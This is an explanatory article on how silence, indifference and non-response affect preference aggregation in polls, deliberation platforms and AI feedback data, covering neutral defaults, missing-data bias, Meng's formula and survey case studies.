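# Silence and indifference when AI systems aggregate people's views

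## What is the difference between silence and indifference?

Preference aggregation combines many people's votes, ratings or comments into one collective result. Elections and opinion polls do this, and so do a growing number of AI systems. These systems summarise what residents think of a plan, turn public comments into rules for a chatbot, or learn from paid raters which replies people like. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns individual answers into the result, such as counting hands or averaging scores. Its input is usually a vote matrix, a table with one row for each participant and one column for each statement or proposal. In practice, most of the cells are empty.

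If such a table has a row for everyone the decision affects, a city resident's cell under the statement "The chatbot should decline questions about medication" could be empty for nine different reasons, and only the last is indifference. Perhaps nobody invited her to take part. Perhaps she was invited but the platform never showed her the statement, or she saw it and skipped it because she was busy. She may have read it and not known enough about medication to say. She may have known a good deal and still been unable to weigh the benefit of quick help against the danger of wrong help. She may have held a firm view and feared that her employer would see it. She may have trusted the other residents to settle the matter, or thought the consultation was a sham and refused to take part in protest. Or she may have thought answering and declining such questions were equally good policies.

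Silence is the absence of an answer, whatever its cause. Indifference is a judgement that two options are equally good, which a person may or may not express. Survey researchers call silence non-response. It is unit non-response if a person doesn't answer the survey at all, and item non-response if they answer other questions but skip this one. Some acts that look like silence are answers. A participant who presses a "pass" button has explicitly declined to agree or disagree, and a voter who hands in an empty ballot on purpose has cast a blank vote.

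Abstention is harder to place. It means not voting although one was entitled and able to, so it already contains a claim about the person's situation. Eaves (2018), in *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing*, notes that referendums usually count everyone who did not vote as having abstained. For Eaves that is legitimate only if all those entitled to vote knew that they could and decided not to. The resident whom nobody invited fails this condition, and so does the one who never saw the statement. (Formal voting theory keeps blank, absent and ineligible voters apart for similar reasons.)

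A real vote matrix also covers fewer people than the table above. It has rows only for participants, meaning people who gave at least one answer. The affected parties are a wider group: everyone whose interests the decision touches, whether or not they were asked. An affected party who never took part has no row, and therefore no empty cells, so someone who inspects only the matrix will not notice that she is missing.

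### Indifferent or undecided

Being unable to compare two options is easily confused with finding them equally good, because the person has no favourite in either case. The standard test is to improve one option slightly and see whether the person now prefers it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the best-known example, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make the legal career better than the musical one. Raz thought this conclusion was wrong because the person may be just as torn as before, so the careers were not equal to begin with. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument, but R. Duncan Luce had already published a version about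 preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

One way to test whether a person is indifferent between two options or undecided is to improve one of them slightly. An indifferent person will then choose the improved option, but an undecided person may not. Economists call the undecided person's preferences incomplete because she does not rank some pairs of options at all, even as ties.

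Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, disputed many economists' long-held assumption that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. They relaxed the usual consistency condition on choices and showed that an outside observer can then tell, from the choices alone, where a person is indifferent and where she is indecisive. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, apply the same method to people who choose differently on different occasions, and give an example with the same structure as Raz's case. A person picks each option half the time when offered *x* or *z*, and does the same when offered *x* or *y*, but always takes *y* when offered *y* or *z*. If she varied her choices because she was indifferent, *x* would be equal to both *y* and *z*, so *y* could not be better than *z*. It is more sensible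 to conclude that she is sure she prefers *y* to *z* and is undecided about how *x* compares with either.

One explanation for why people choose this way is that they care about several things at once. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a self-driving car, where speed conflicts with safety. Suppose one way of driving scores 5 for speed and 2 for safety, and another scores 2 for speed and 5 for safety. Neither is at least as good on both counts, so a person who refuses to trade speed against safety has no preference. If the first way's speed score rises to 6, it is better than before, but it is still less safe than the second, so the person still has no preference between them.

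Philosophers disagree about what the small improvement argument proves. Some think the options have a definite ranking that the person doesn't know enough to see. Others think "at least as good as" is vague. Like "bald", it has borderline cases, so it can be indeterminate which of the two careers is better or whether they are equal. Chang thinks options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

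A more practical worry is that some people notice a difference in value only above a threshold, a case Luce also studied. If *z*, *x* and *y* have values 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and a person notices only differences greater than 1, she will see that *y* beats *z* but waver over the other two pairs. This is the same pattern as above, even though the three options have a clear order. We therefore cannot tell from the test whether indecision comes from deep conflict or coarse perception. This matters less for someone reading a vote matrix, because none of these accounts justifies recording "equal" for a person who could not decide.

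There is some experimental evidence that people can be indifferent between some options and undecided about others. Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, showed 282 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them tick as many items as they liked. One menu, drawn at random, determined their reward. Someone who had ticked everything on it received a random item, which makes no difference to an indifferent person but is a risk for anyone with a favourite. Part of the group could also answer "I'm not choosing now", for a small fee. Because an undecided person might still tick everything, Gerasimou looked for the model of choice that came closest to each person's whole record rather than relying on single answers. Ordinary maximisation with complete preferences fitted 35% of the subjects best, and models with incomplete preferences fitted 21% best. For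 nearly two thirds of that second group, Gerasimou could separate the pairs of items a person was indifferent between from the pairs they were undecided about. The remaining 44% of subjects fitted none of these models well, and choosing gift cards is very different from judging public policy, so the percentages should not be applied to policy views, although people probably have both states there too.

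Forcing an answer also has a drawback. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) found in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* that subjects who were free to put off a choice chose more consistently than those who had to pick, and Gerasimou later found the same.

Gerasimou also gives a group example in which Anna prefers a tree-planting programme to a playground, while Basel and Cora find the two equally good. If each must name one option, Basel and Cora may both happen to name the playground, which then wins by two votes to one although nobody prefers it and Anna is worse off. If they may name both, tree planting wins by three votes to two. If Basel and Cora were instead undecided, Gerasimou argues, there may be reason to postpone the decision and give them information first. A community leader therefore needs to distinguish indifference from indecision to know whether to act or wait.

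### Where AI systems collect answers

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two kinds of work. One uses voting theory to analyse how AI training combines people's feedback, and the other uses AI to help groups deliberate. Both produce data with empty cells, where a person has given no response.

Deliberation platforms include Polis, where participants write short statements and react to those of others, and Remesh, which uses algorithms to predict reactions it did not collect. The Habermas Machine, a language model that acts as a mediator, drafts group statements from what members have written. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes the vote matrix behind such platforms. In its simplest form, a cell holds 1 if the participant approves of an idea, 0 if she does not, and a star if her attitude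 is unknown, so that a missing answer is not counted as disapproval. Grossi explains that stars are unavoidable because participants come and go, new ideas keep arriving after some people have left, and there are soon too many ideas for anyone to read. A star that arises for these reasons reflects the process and carries no information about what the person thinks.

Training a language model on human preferences works differently. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such picks developers train a reward model, a program that gives any reply a score, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers reply *a* to reply *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

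P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of *a* − score of *b*))

If two options have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being picked, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scored option's chance to about 73%. An indifferent rater who must pick will pick more or less at random, and a torn rater may do the same. In both cases the picks split about evenly, so the reward model learns equal scores. It cannot learn the pattern that Ok and Tserenjigmid describe, because the score of *x* cannot equal the scores of both *y* and *z* when *y* scores higher than *z*.

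Raters could be given more answers to choose from. Following Eliaz and Ok, Drago and colleagues allow four answers to a comparison: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Most datasets offer fewer options. Even a plain "indifferent" option is uncommon, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), because a tie seems to provide no useful information about the two replies.

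A filled cell can also mislead, because people with no opinion sometimes answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers "non-attitudes." Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data contain many of them. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency is an imperfect sign of having no opinion, since a person may also form a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that the two cases overlap. Still, if pressing people for answers fills cells with noise, a high response rate doesn't guarantee a good matrix.

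The newest source of input is the simulated voter, a language model that answers in place of a person. This is a form of imputation, which means replacing a missing answer with an estimated one. Grossi objects to imputation on democratic grounds because it attributes to participants attitudes they never agreed to. Language models can also fill in missing preferences without flagging the gap. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions that the lists sometimes could not settle, such as how many people prefer one option to another when some comparisons are absent. Accuracy was far lower on the unanswerable questions than on matching answerable ones, and it fell almost to zero in several settings. When asked to compare two bundles of goods that the stated preferences did not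 rank, the models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. Their answers rarely identified this as an assumption. Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as an option helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option on questions that did have an answer. Newer models have replaced all four and may do better, but the failure still matters because readers of a summary written this way cannot tell that any preferences were missing.

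### A decision with 100 affected people

In a simple example, a decision between two proposals, A and B, affects 100 people. The response rate is the share of affected people who answered.

| Proposal | Agree | Disagree | No answer | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 18 | 40 | 60% |
| B | 16 | 4 | 80 | 20% |

More people agreed with A, but B had a higher rate of agreement among those who answered, at four in five compared with seven in ten for A. The counts do not show why 40 people are silent on A and 80 on B. Someone may have added B on the last afternoon, so that most people never saw it, or everyone may have seen it and some did not care to answer. The counts also do not show how many people answered both. There could be anywhere from 60 to 80 participants, which leaves between 20 and 40 people with no row in the vote matrix.

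Whoever picks the aggregation rule also decides how to treat these 120 missing answers, even if the decision is to leave them out. One simple option, the neutral default, records each as the midpoint of the scale, the same value it would give someone who said she was indifferent.

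## What happens to a result when missing answers are counted as neutral?

In the example of 100 people and two proposals, counting missing answers as neutral changes the winner. If the count leaves out the silent, B wins by 80% to 70%. If each missing answer counts as half an agreement, A wins, with 42 + 20 = 62% to B's 16 + 40 = 56%. One could also count silence as opposition or as consent.

| Treatment of the silent | A | B | Winner |
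|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 70% | 80% | B |
| Count each as one half | 62% | 56% | A |
| Count each as opposed | 42% | 16% | A |
| Count each as consenting | 82% | 96% | B |

The bottom two rows are also the lowest and highest results possible, whatever the silent think, and survey researchers use such figures as bounds.

Each way of treating missing answers has its users or defenders. *Blanks (Xs)*, a page by advocates of score voting, argues for dropping blanks from a candidate's average. *Values clarification workshops to improve abortion knowledge, attitudes and intentions*, a study in 12 countries, "conservatively coded" unanswered questions about people's intentions as "no". The old maxim "Who stays silent consents" can mean that a silent voter accepts the proposal. In *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023), it means that she counts as having voted for whatever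 the outcome is, which may not be the proposal. When the outcome is an average, this is the same as leaving her out, because adding a value equal to the average doesn't change it.

How far language models overstate human consensus also depends on how researchers treat quiet members. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares simulated groups with 100 human groups. The human groups reached full consensus 24% of the time under the dataset's default scoring, which carries members' earlier solutions forward. That rose to 52% when only submitted answers counted, and to 57% when only members who had posted a message counted.

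### How the response rate shrinks a result

Let *r* be the response rate and *p* the share who agree among those who answered. If a share *q* of the silent would have agreed, total support is

support = *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*

The data do not contain *q*, so each treatment supplies a guess. Leaving out the silent sets *q* equal to *p*, counting them as opposed sets it to 0, and counting them as consenting sets it to 1. The neutral default sets it to one half, which gives

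neutral score = *rp* + (1 − *r*)/2 = 1/2 + *r*(*p* − 1/2)

The right-hand form shows that counting missing answers as neutral multiplies a proposal's distance from 50% by its response rate. Among those who answered, support for A is 20 points above 50%, and 0.6 × 20 = 12, so A's result is 62%. Support for B is 30 points above 50%, but 0.2 × 30 = 6, so B's result is 56%. B would match A at a response rate of 40% if four in five respondents still agreed with it.

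Counting missing answers as neutral gives the same ranking as subtracting disagreements from agreements, which gives 24 for A and 12 for B. Websites and pollsters often publish such net counts. Miller objects in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* that an item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings then beats one that 60% of raters liked, only because more people rated it. In a June 2026 poll of 1,000 registered US voters by Napolitan News Service (2026), 12% viewed the journalist Bari Weiss favourably and 28% unfavourably, a net score of −16. For the commentator Tucker Carlson, the figures were 30% and 48%, a net score of −18. Weiss ranks higher, yet among people with an opinion, only 30% were favourable to Weiss, against 38% for Carlson. This happens because fewer people had an opinion of Weiss, and counting missing answers as neutral also pulls low scores up towards one half.

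Counting missing answers as neutral can help an obscure option beat one that a majority supports. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) warns that treating abstention as a middle grade "could even be disastrous", because a candidate known only to supporters would get a positive score. If three people agree with a proposal and 97 are silent, counting each silence as half an agreement gives it a score of 51.5%, which puts it ahead of a proposal that everybody answered and 51% supported.

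More often, the neutral default makes questions that few people answered look uncontroversial. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 people on who should lead in regulating AI. The federal government got 52% and the states 15%, while 33% were not sure. Among those who chose, 78% wanted federal leadership, but the figure falls to 68.5% if each "not sure" counts as half a vote for federal leadership. (These people did respond, but the arithmetic is the same as for missing answers.) The measured spread of opinion shrinks too. If participants split evenly between −1 and 1, the variance of their answers is 1. Adding the silent as zeros reduces the variance to the response rate, so at a rate of 5% an evenly divided question looks like one on which nearly everyone is indifferent. Annenberg's pollsters avoid the problem by reporting the unsure in a separate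 column and, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) explains, keeping them in the denominator. Readers can then apply whichever treatment they think right.

When missing answers are counted as neutral, the agreement a proposal needs among respondents to reach a fixed pass mark also depends on the response rate. If the pass mark is *T* and a fraction *r* of people answer, agreement among respondents must be at least 1/2 + (*T* − 1/2)/*r*. With a pass mark of 60%, a proposal needs 60% agreement if everyone answers, 70% if half do and 90% if a quarter do. Below a response rate of 20%, it fails even if every respondent agrees.

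The neutral default thus works like an unannounced quorum. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) sets out a rule with two conditions, a minimum number of votes and a minimum share in favour, so that people can see which one a proposal failed. Italy's referendum of June 2025 failed because too few people voted. Italy News Online's *No quorum reached in June 2025 referendum* (2025) gives about 89% in favour on one question of labour law, at a turnout of 30.6%. A neutral default would have put support at 62%, and counting the absent as opposed would have put it at 27%. Shelton (2025) reported in *Italy* that the prime minister had encouraged people not to vote, so some of those who stayed away were probably opposed, which makes 62% hard to defend as an estimate of opinion.

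Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, shows how a pass mark can disadvantage small groups even without a neutral default. Users write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes, and X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the original algorithm, which stores a missing rating as "null" rather than as a middling one. Still, a note needs enough ratings to show support on both sides. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that X published 7.76% of Greek notes and 10.85% of notes worldwide. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 worldwide. When they reweighted the Greek notes to match the worldwide distribution of ratings per note, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, so Greek notes mostly lacked raters rather than agreement. The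 adjustment is imperfect because published notes may go on to attract more ratings, but someone who looked only at which notes appeared could not have seen the shortage.

### When the silent have more at stake

So far each person has counted equally. Suppose instead that a plan affects 80 people, of whom 60 answer and gain 1 unit each, while 20 are silent and lose 5 units each. Counting the silent people as neutral gives a total of +60, but the true total is 60 − 100 = −40. Leaving them out and applying the average gain of 1 to all 80 people gives +80, which is even further from the true total. With 60 people gaining 1 each, the plan does net harm if the other 20 lose more than 3 each.

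Persuading the 20 to vote would not be enough to fix this. Even if they all voted against the plan, it would pass by 60 to 20, because a yes-or-no vote doesn't record how much each person stands to lose. To get the sign right, the organisers would need to learn both who is against the plan and how badly it would hurt them. Recording a silent person as zero on a scale of gains and losses is a strong claim, since it means the plan makes no difference to her.

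### When one half is a good guess

Counting missing answers as neutral gives the right average if the people who didn't answer really are indifferent, or if they split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing. An analyst who averages only the answers given is assuming, without stating it, that those people agree at the same rate as the people who answered.

If neither assumption holds exactly, the better guess is the one closer to *q*. For B, the neutral default assumes 50% and leaving the silent out assumes 80%, so the midpoint is 65%. The neutral default is more accurate if fewer than 65% of the silent would agree with B, and leaving them out is more accurate if more than 65% would.

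Elections show how hard it is to know in advance whether neutral is a good estimate for missing answers. According to the Pew Research Center, Americans who did not vote in 2024 were split between Trump and Harris, but nonvoters had preferred the Democrat in both 2016 and 2020. ABC 17 News reports that nonvoters favored Trump by 44% to 40% in 2024 and Biden by 11 points in 2020. Counting nonvoters as evenly split would have been a good estimate in 2024 but a worse one in 2020.

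Leaving out people who don't answer makes the result less stable, even when they resemble everyone else. *Generative AI voting* (2024) simulated abstention by removing randomly chosen voters from elections that select several projects. When half the voters were removed, an average of 3.59 projects were added to or dropped from the set of winners under a rule that favours the projects with the most support. Under the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget, the average was 1.87.

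Őri, Vass and colleagues (2023) tested the neutral default on people who answer "don't know" in *Psychometric validation of the Reported and Intended Behaviour Scale (RIBS) in Hungary*. The scale measures willingness to live near, work with or befriend people with mental health problems, and its designers advise scoring "don't know" as the midpoint. Of 5,141 Hungarian participants, 824 gave that answer at least once. The median total was 15 with the recommended scoring and 16 without those 824 people. The recommended scoring therefore gave a median slightly closer to the total's midpoint of 12, as the formula predicts. People who answered "don't know" also differed from those who chose "neither agree nor disagree" in their personal experience of mental illness, which suggests that the two answers mean different things. The sample was young and nearly nine-tenths female, so the size of the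 effect may differ in other groups.

Choosing the midpoint is an unreliable sign of neutrality. *Middle alternatives revisited* put a follow-up question to respondents who had picked the middle answer and found that the vast majority had no opinion and had picked it to save face. Counting missing answers as neutral adds people who didn't answer to a category that already contains many people without a view.

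Some evidence favours recoding. In a health survey, Denman, Baldwin and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing “I Don’t Know” Responses and Missing Survey Data*, found that related attitudes correlated more strongly when they recoded "don't know" as neutral, or as the mean, than when they excluded it. The correlations were strongest when interviewers encouraged people to use the scale after a first "don't know", which cut the share who gave that answer from 55.7% to 19.6%. Some of the new answers may have been non-attitudes, but pure noise would have weakened the correlations. The researchers did not originally design the study for this comparison, so it offers only modest support for recoding or asking again. If asking again is impossible, the neutral default can still serve as a check. *Adult respondents’ perceptions of child abuse and formal child-protection institutions* treats "I do not know"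 as missing in its main analysis, then repeats the scoring with the midpoint to see whether the result depends on that choice.

### Caution when answers are few

A better argument for the neutral default is that it discourages people from acting on thin evidence. Miller points out that a plain average ranks an item with two positive ratings and no negative ratings above an item with 100 positive ratings and one negative. Pulling both scores towards the middle would correct this. Wojcik and colleagues made Community Notes cautious for a similar reason. They thought showing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one, so they set the algorithm to keep note scores close to zero unless the ratings gave strong reason to move them.

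This kind of caution works differently from the neutral default. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, give the basic step as

note score = (sum of adjusted ratings) / (*n* + λ)

Here *n* is the number of ratings, the adjustment removes each rater's leniency and political leaning, and λ is a fixed number. The effect is the same as adding λ imaginary ratings of zero. If λ were 10, the formula would halve the average of a note with 10 ratings, but it would take only 9% off with 100 ratings and 1% with 1,000. The pull fades as evidence arrives. (Polis also adds a small, fixed number of imaginary votes in some of its calculations.)

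The neutral default adds one imaginary neutral vote for every silent person, however many there are. If 100,000 people in a city of a million answer, it multiplies their average lean by 0.1, just as it would for 10 answers from a group of 100, even though chance in who answers matters far less with 100,000 answers than with 10. A low response rate is still a good reason to worry that silent people differ from those who answered, however many answered. But that uncertainty should be reported as a range of possible results, and the neutral default gives only a single number in the middle of that range.

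In the running example, an ordinary correction for small numbers of votes does not change the winner. With ten imaginary votes added to each proposal, split evenly, A scores 67% and B 70%. A overtakes B only when each gets more than 20 imaginary votes, which is more than the number of real votes on B. Counting missing answers as neutral adds 40 imaginary votes to A and 80 to B. Miller's remedy is to rank items by the lower end of a confidence interval, the Wilson interval, which is wider when there are fewer ratings. At the usual 95% level, that gives 57.5% for A and 58.4% for B, so B stays just ahead. These figures treat the respondents as a random sample, so they account for chance but not for any difference in views between people who answered and people who didn't.

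Treating people whose views are unknown as neutral can also give some of them too much influence. The Community Notes algorithm assumes that a new rater is politically neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate their position. Goyal and colleagues call this "both a strength and a vulnerability". The assumption keeps the estimates stable, but it means the algorithm treats partisan newcomers as neutral, and neutral raters' opinions move a note's score most.

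A system can be cautious without assigning views to anyone. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, a note counts as helpful if it scores at least 0.40 and unhelpful if it scores −0.08 or below. Anything in between is labelled "needs more ratings", which is imprecise because a note with many ratings and a middling score gets the same label. For proposal B, the organisers could publish that 16 of 20 respondents agreed and 80 people have not answered, and hold the decision open while they ask more of those 80 people.

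## Why do people not answer, and when does their silence bias a result?

Whether an analyst can safely leave out people who did not answer depends on why their answers are missing. Statisticians usually distinguish three cases, a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

Answers are *missing completely at random* if the chance that an answer is missing doesn't depend on the person or her view. For example, a platform might show each resident ten statements picked at random from a list of 200. Residents who never saw the statement about medication would then hold the same mix of views as those who did, apart from chance differences. Leaving them out makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

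Answers are *missing at random* if whether people answer depends on traits that the organisers know, such as age, but not on opinion among people who share those traits. The name is confusing because these gaps do follow a pattern. For example, a town has 1,000 people, half of them under 50. In the younger half, 80% support a proposal, and in the older half, 40% do, so overall support is 60%. If 400 younger and 100 older people answer, and each group's respondents are typical of it, 360 of the 500 respondents agree, which is 72%. An analyst who knows everyone's age can give the two halves equal weight and get back to 60%.

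Answers are *missing not at random* if, even among people with the same known traits, whether someone answers depends on what their answer would be. Suppose some older residents who dislike the proposal are embarrassed to say so and skip the question, so that 70 of the 100 older respondents agree instead of 40. The raw figure is now 78%. Adjusting for age lowers it only to 75%, which is still 15 points too high.

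The analyst can't tell from the answers alone which case applies. If 70 of 100 older respondents agree, older people may like the proposal, or those who dislike it may have kept quiet. To find out, the analyst needs outside information, such as an official record, an election result or a follow-up with people who didn't answer.

Knowing why people didn't answer isn't always enough to tell whether their silence biases a result. Being too busy to answer can bias the result on a question about childcare, because the busiest people may be parents with strong views. Fear of an employer is a clearer source of bias, because usually only one of the possible answers would get the person into trouble.

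### How a huge sample can mislead

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error that silence causes. If *f* is the share of people who answered, the respondents' average differs from the whole population's average by

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between answering and opinion across the whole population, with answering counted as 1 and not answering as 0. The standard deviation of opinion, σ, measures how widely views are spread. On a yes-or-no question, it is largest, at 0.5, when people split evenly.

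The respondents' average exceeds the population average by the covariance between answering and opinion, divided by *f*. That covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of answering is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so dividing by *f* gives the formula. The formula assumes that the recorded answers are true, but nothing about how people came to answer. On a yes-or-no question, the error also equals the share who are silent times the gap in agreement between respondents and the silent. Meng's version is useful because it separates the quality of the data, ρ, from the quantity. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people decide for themselves whether to answer.

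In a hypothetical city of a million adults, opinion on a proposal is evenly split. An open consultation draws 100,000 answers, from 11.5% of supporters and 8.5% of opponents. The correlation between answering and supporting the proposal is only 0.05. But the error is that correlation multiplied by √(0.9/0.1) and by the standard deviation of opinion, or 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the consultation shows 57.5% support. The textbook margin of error for 100,000 answers is 0.3 percentage points, so the organisers would be almost certain, wrongly, that most adults support the proposal. A random sample of just 44 people would typically be about as accurate.

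Collecting more answers reduces the error only slowly. If 200,000 people answered and the correlation stayed the same, the error would still be 5 points. About 86% of the city would have to answer to bring it down to 1 point. Inviting fewer people at random and pressing them to reply works better. If 1,000 out of 2,000 randomly invited people answered, √((1 − *f*)/*f*) would be 1, and a correlation of 0.05 would bias the result by 2.5 points, so the textbook margin of about 3 points would be roughly the right size.

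Meng applied the formula to a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering and voting for Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) describes the same case as a difference of only 0.001 in the probability of answering, with Trump voters less likely to answer. When only 1% of people answer, that difference means response rates of roughly 0.95% and 1.05%, so Trump voters were about a tenth less likely to respond. The resulting error is about 2.5 points, enough to change the forecast in a close race. Meng worked backwards from the election result, so the estimate may also reflect people who misreported their vote or changed their minds.

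### Vaccine surveys and the *Literary Digest*

Researchers can rarely measure this kind of error, because they would need to know the true average. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examines a case where they could. It compares three online surveys from early 2021, which asked American adults whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of the doses that states reported.

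| Survey | Whom it invited | Typical size | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Random households with a known phone number or email | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | Members of a panel recruited by post | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC figure. Bradley and colleagues used Meng's formula to calculate that a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been as accurate as the Facebook survey in April 2021.

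The two large surveys overestimated vaccine uptake partly because of who answered. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey underrepresented them by nearly 20 points even after its adjustments, which left out education and race. But the Census survey adjusted for both and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. In Rubin's terms, its answers were not missing at random given the traits it adjusted for. Political party and rural residence may account for some of the rest, but neither large survey asked about party, and there are no undisputed figures for how many Americans support each party.

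The large surveys also overstated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors were only a few points in January and grew through the spring. This could happen even if people's survey habits didn't change. Early on, vaccination depended largely on who was eligible. Once it became a matter of choice, it may have been more closely correlated with willingness to answer a survey. A sample's accuracy on one question, or in one month, may therefore not carry over to the next.

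The CDC count had errors too, but when the researchers repeated their analysis assuming it was off by 5% or 10%, that was not enough to explain the large surveys' errors. Being small doesn't in itself make a survey accurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys they checked also missed the CDC figure. Axios-Ipsos did well because of how it recruited, which included giving internet access and tablets to panel members who had none. An open online consultation is more like the Facebook survey, because its respondents are people who are already online and choose to respond. Its results also can't be checked against anything like the CDC count, because nobody keeps an official record of opinions.

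The best-known failure of a large sample came in 1936, when the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed ten million postcard ballots and got back more than two million. History Matters reproduces the magazine's count of 1,293,669 for the Republican Alfred Landon and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. According to American University, the magazine gave Roosevelt 40.9% of the vote, but he won 60.8%. One would expect an error of that size, about 20 percentage points, from a random sample of six voters.

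Lusinchi's *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* examines the usual explanation for the poll's failure, that the magazine took its names mainly from telephone books and car registrations and so reached mostly well-off people. But fewer than a quarter of the people it reached sent the ballot back, which added a separate bias that a better mailing list would not have fixed.

### What "don't know" can hide

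Silence on a single question can bias a result too. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, Berinsky (1999) studied a question about school integration in the 1992 National Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. Interviewers asked respondents whether they had been concerned enough about the issue to favour one side and, if so, whether the federal government should make sure that black and white children went to the same schools or stay out of the matter. Of all respondents, 35.3% took no side. Of the rest, 49.4% wanted the government to act.

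Berinsky suspected that some people who gave no opinion were opponents who feared looking racist. He did not assume they were racist, since people can oppose a federal policy for other reasons. To test his suspicion, he fitted two equations jointly. The first predicted whether a person would give an opinion, using factors such as her political knowledge, how often she discussed politics and how many calls it took to reach her. The second predicted which side she would take, using her party, her values and her attitudes on race. Both included age, income, education and other background traits.

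The test compares what the two equations leave unexplained. Some people answer even though what is known about them suggests they wouldn't. If these unexpected respondents also favour integration more than the second equation predicts, then whatever led them to answer is associated with favouring integration, and people who didn't answer probably favour it less. Berinsky estimated the correlation between the two unexplained parts at 0.753, which is strong. Correcting for it cut estimated support from 49.4% to 35.9%. For overall support to be that low, only about one in ten of the people who didn't answer could have been in favour.

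That is a bold conclusion about people who gave no answer, and it depends on the model. For example, the model assumes that political knowledge affects whether people answer but doesn't directly affect which side they take, which is debatable. Berinsky tested the method on a case with a known outcome, the 1989 election for mayor of New York. David Dinkins, who was black, ran against Rudolph Giuliani, who was white, after a summer of racial tension. In a poll that ended the day before the vote, 14% were undecided, and Dinkins had 56.4% of those who chose between the two. He won with 51.2%. Berinsky's model put Dinkins at 55.3% without the correction and at 51.8% with it. Although a single election can't validate a method, and some voters may have changed their minds or lied to the pollster, the correction brought the estimate close to the result.

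Berinsky's book *Silent Voices* (2004) describes "exclusion bias", in which polls leave out the preferences of people who say they don't know. He found that this made the public look more liberal than it was on race and more conservative than it was on welfare. People with little money or education have the most to gain from welfare programmes but are less likely to give an opinion on them, so polls understate support. No single rule for interpreting silence, such as counting it as opposition, would have corrected both biases.

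LSE (2023) reports that Americans with lower incomes are more reluctant to state political opinions in surveys. Over sixty years, about 11% of answers to a question about the country's most important problem were "don't know" or "no opinion", about as many as named health care, civil rights and social welfare combined. Laurison (2015), in *The Willingness to State an Opinion*, argues that people with lower incomes are less likely to feel entitled to hold political opinions. If so, making a consultation quicker and easier to use won't be enough to bring them in. Surveys usually record income and education, so analysts can adjust for part of this gap, but they can't do the same for views that people hide out of embarrassment.

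### When there is no opinion to hide

Berinsky's correction assumes that people who decline to answer have a view, or at least a leaning. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no view, even among those who answer. He used interviews in which interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice, whereas ten in twenty would do so by tossing a coin. If everyone either held a fixed view or guessed, only six in twenty held a view, because seven of the other fourteen would match by luck.

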